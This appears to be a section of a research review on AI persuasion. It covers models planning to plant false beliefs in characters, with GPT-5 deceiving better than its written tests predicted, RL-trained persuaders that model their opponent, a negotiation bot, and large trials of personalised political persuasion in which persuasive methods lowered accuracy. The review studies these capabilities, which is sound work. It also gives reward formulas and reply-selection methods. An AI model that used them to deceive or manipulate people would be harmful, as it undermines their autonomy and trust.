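In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion without rhetoric. The model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it could let him see the clock there, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks involve what one character believes about another's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

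GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. Every model, like the human participants, succeeded less often at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. Slater and colleagues see this gap as mildly good news for safety, but it was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model.

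This fits with o3's results in revealed games. The characters do exactly as they're told and believe what they see, so the model never has to find out what anyone thinks. Under these conditions, GPT-5 could plan several steps ahead to make a character believe something, even something false.

Written tests predicted this poorly. For each task, the researchers also had the models read a matching story and answer questions about the characters' beliefs. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong for 102 of the 440 false-belief tasks, yet it succeeded in 74 of those 102 when it had to act. A developer who judged GPT-5's ability to deceive by these questions would have underestimated it.

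### Persuaders trained with a model of their opponent

o3 received information about its target without any special training in how to use it. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained persuaders to use such information. Before each message, their system does two things:

1. The persuader lists three objections that the opponent might have.
2. A small separate network reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the opponent agrees with each objection.

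Both go into the persuader's prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for shifting the opponent's agreement with the main claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If agreement rises, the reward is

(agreement after − agreement before) / (1 − agreement before)

Moving an opponent from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore scores 0.25, while moving one from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.5, because someone who already mostly agrees is harder to move further.

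The table gives the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, across three sets of topics and three language-model opponents.

| Persuader | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | With opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

The opponent model improved results by 20% and 12% over reinforcement learning alone. Both small persuaders beat GPT-4o, which scored 12.5. In ten-turn conversations, the Qwen persuader with the opponent model kept improving, while the one without it levelled off and then declined. The trained persuader also conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the original, and relied less on emotional language.

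Predictions of the opponent's opinions made little difference to models without the training. They changed the untrained Qwen's average score from 8.4 to 8.2 against one opponent and GPT-4o's from 10.2 to 11.7. The trained Qwen scored 14.5 without the predictions and 19.2 with them. It scored about the same when it received the opponent's actual opinions instead, so the prediction network was good enough.

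o3 used information about the bot very well without such training, but there the bot's values almost completely determined the right move. Knowing that someone half-accepts an objection, by contrast, doesn't tell you what to say about it.

It's unclear how far these results apply to people. The Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the opponent model than without it when facing one of the two opponents it hadn't trained with, so an opponent model can fail to transfer even from one language model to another. Human judges who read 100 of the conversations mostly agreed with the opponents' own reports of their final opinions. This confirms that the opponents seemed persuaded, but it doesn't show that a person would have been.

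An older system makes the calculation behind such persuaders easier to see. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2021), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, built a program that haggles over second-hand goods. It guesses the opponent's type from the conversation, predicts how that type would respond to each possible move, and estimates how good the resulting position would be. It then chooses moves with probability proportional to

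(probability under ordinary training) × exp(expected value after the opponent's reply / β)

where a smaller β makes it rely more on its predictions.

In a made-up example, the program is buying a camera. A deal at $230 is worth 0.8 to it, a deal at $240 is worth 0.4, and no deal is worth −0.5. A stubborn seller would accept $230 with probability 0.3 and $240 with probability 0.7. The expected values of the two offers are −0.11 and 0.13, so the program favors $240. An easygoing seller would accept $230 with probability 0.8 and $240 with probability 0.95. The expected values are then 0.54 and 0.36, so her being easygoing leads the program to favor the lower offer.

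The real results had the same pattern. The program reached agreement in 56% of negotiations with a mixture of simulated opponents, compared with 47% for a version that did not predict responses. With cooperative opponents the rate rose from 57% to 88%, but the program kept nearly all the benefit of these deals, which scored 0.03 on a fairness scale where 1 means meeting in the middle. Predicting responses raised the fairness score for deals with competitive opponents from 0.32 to 0.55 but barely improved it for deals with cooperative ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mature system of this kind could lead to less fair deals with people.

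### Large trials of personalised messages

Trials with people have mostly tested something simpler, which is whether a model persuades better when it receives a few facts about the target.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States hold short debates on political and social questions with GPT-4 or with another person. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants whose GPT-4 opponent had this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than participants whose human opponent lacked it. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the information.

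This result compares a personalised machine with an ordinary person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, though it was reported as proof that personalisation works. Testing that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The researchers first reported that difference as significant (p = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives a 49% increase in the odds, with an uncertainty interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (p = 0.07), so the facts may have helped a lot or not at all.

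Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far more precise test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect was about 8 points with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The table shows how many points each change added.

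| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using information about the target | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change, commercial models | 0.63 |

The researchers tried three ways of using information about the target. They put the target's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and gave those details to the component that chose the replies. No method added more than one point.

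The last two rows show that a listener model can make a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and this predictor chose the best. The design is close to Andreas and Klein's caption system, but it selects replies for belief change rather than for helping a listener pick the right picture. This method raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with an ordinary version of GPT-4o.

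Knowing how listeners in general respond to a reply therefore seems more useful for political persuasion than knowing a particular listener's age and party. The conversations also averaged seven turns, so a persuader without a profile could still learn a good deal about the target from what they wrote.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Using the predictor with open models lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points, and telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered it from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, because telling a model to make up facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

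### Why the trials differ

With the correction, the results of the two large trials hardly conflict. Their headline results differed mostly because of the choice of comparison. Salvi and colleagues also had only about 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a series of political experiments. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three of them, but it proved ineffective in a fourth that included a control group without personalisation. The paper also notes that some researchers personalise using a person's existing opinion and others using age or education, and it cites the view that richer traits such as personality or moral values are needed.

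*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, but messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader with an inaccurate model of the listener may be better off with none, and the same may be true of a chatbot trying to comfort someone.

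What people say about a persuader is a weak guide to its effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated.

### Longer relationships and distressed users

Most of these conversations lasted about ten minutes, between strangers, on questions like whether students should wear uniforms. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. That shows a single conversation can have a lasting effect, but not what a hundred conversations with the same chatbot would do. In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), giving a chatbot access to earlier chats made users more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, with no measurable effect on their social or emotional health.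 People usually give a friend's advice more weight, so remembering earlier chats might make a chatbot more persuasive in a way that knowing users' demographics doesn't.

The trials with people also didn't include a model trained to predict how its words will be interpreted. Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor estimated how much a person's view of one political statement would change, not how the person would interpret a sentence. CToM's training comes closer because it teaches a model to predict a user's reply to each draft, but Zeng and colleagues used it for problem solving rather than persuasion. A persuader with that skill might do much better than o3 at discovering what a target wants.

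None of these experiments recruited people in distress. If personal information added 20 points to a model's persuasive effect on the 2% of people who are frightened or desperate, and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Nothing suggests that this happened in their trial, but to rule it out, researchers would have to recruit enough vulnerable people to analyse separately, and try to persuade them only of things that would do them no harm.
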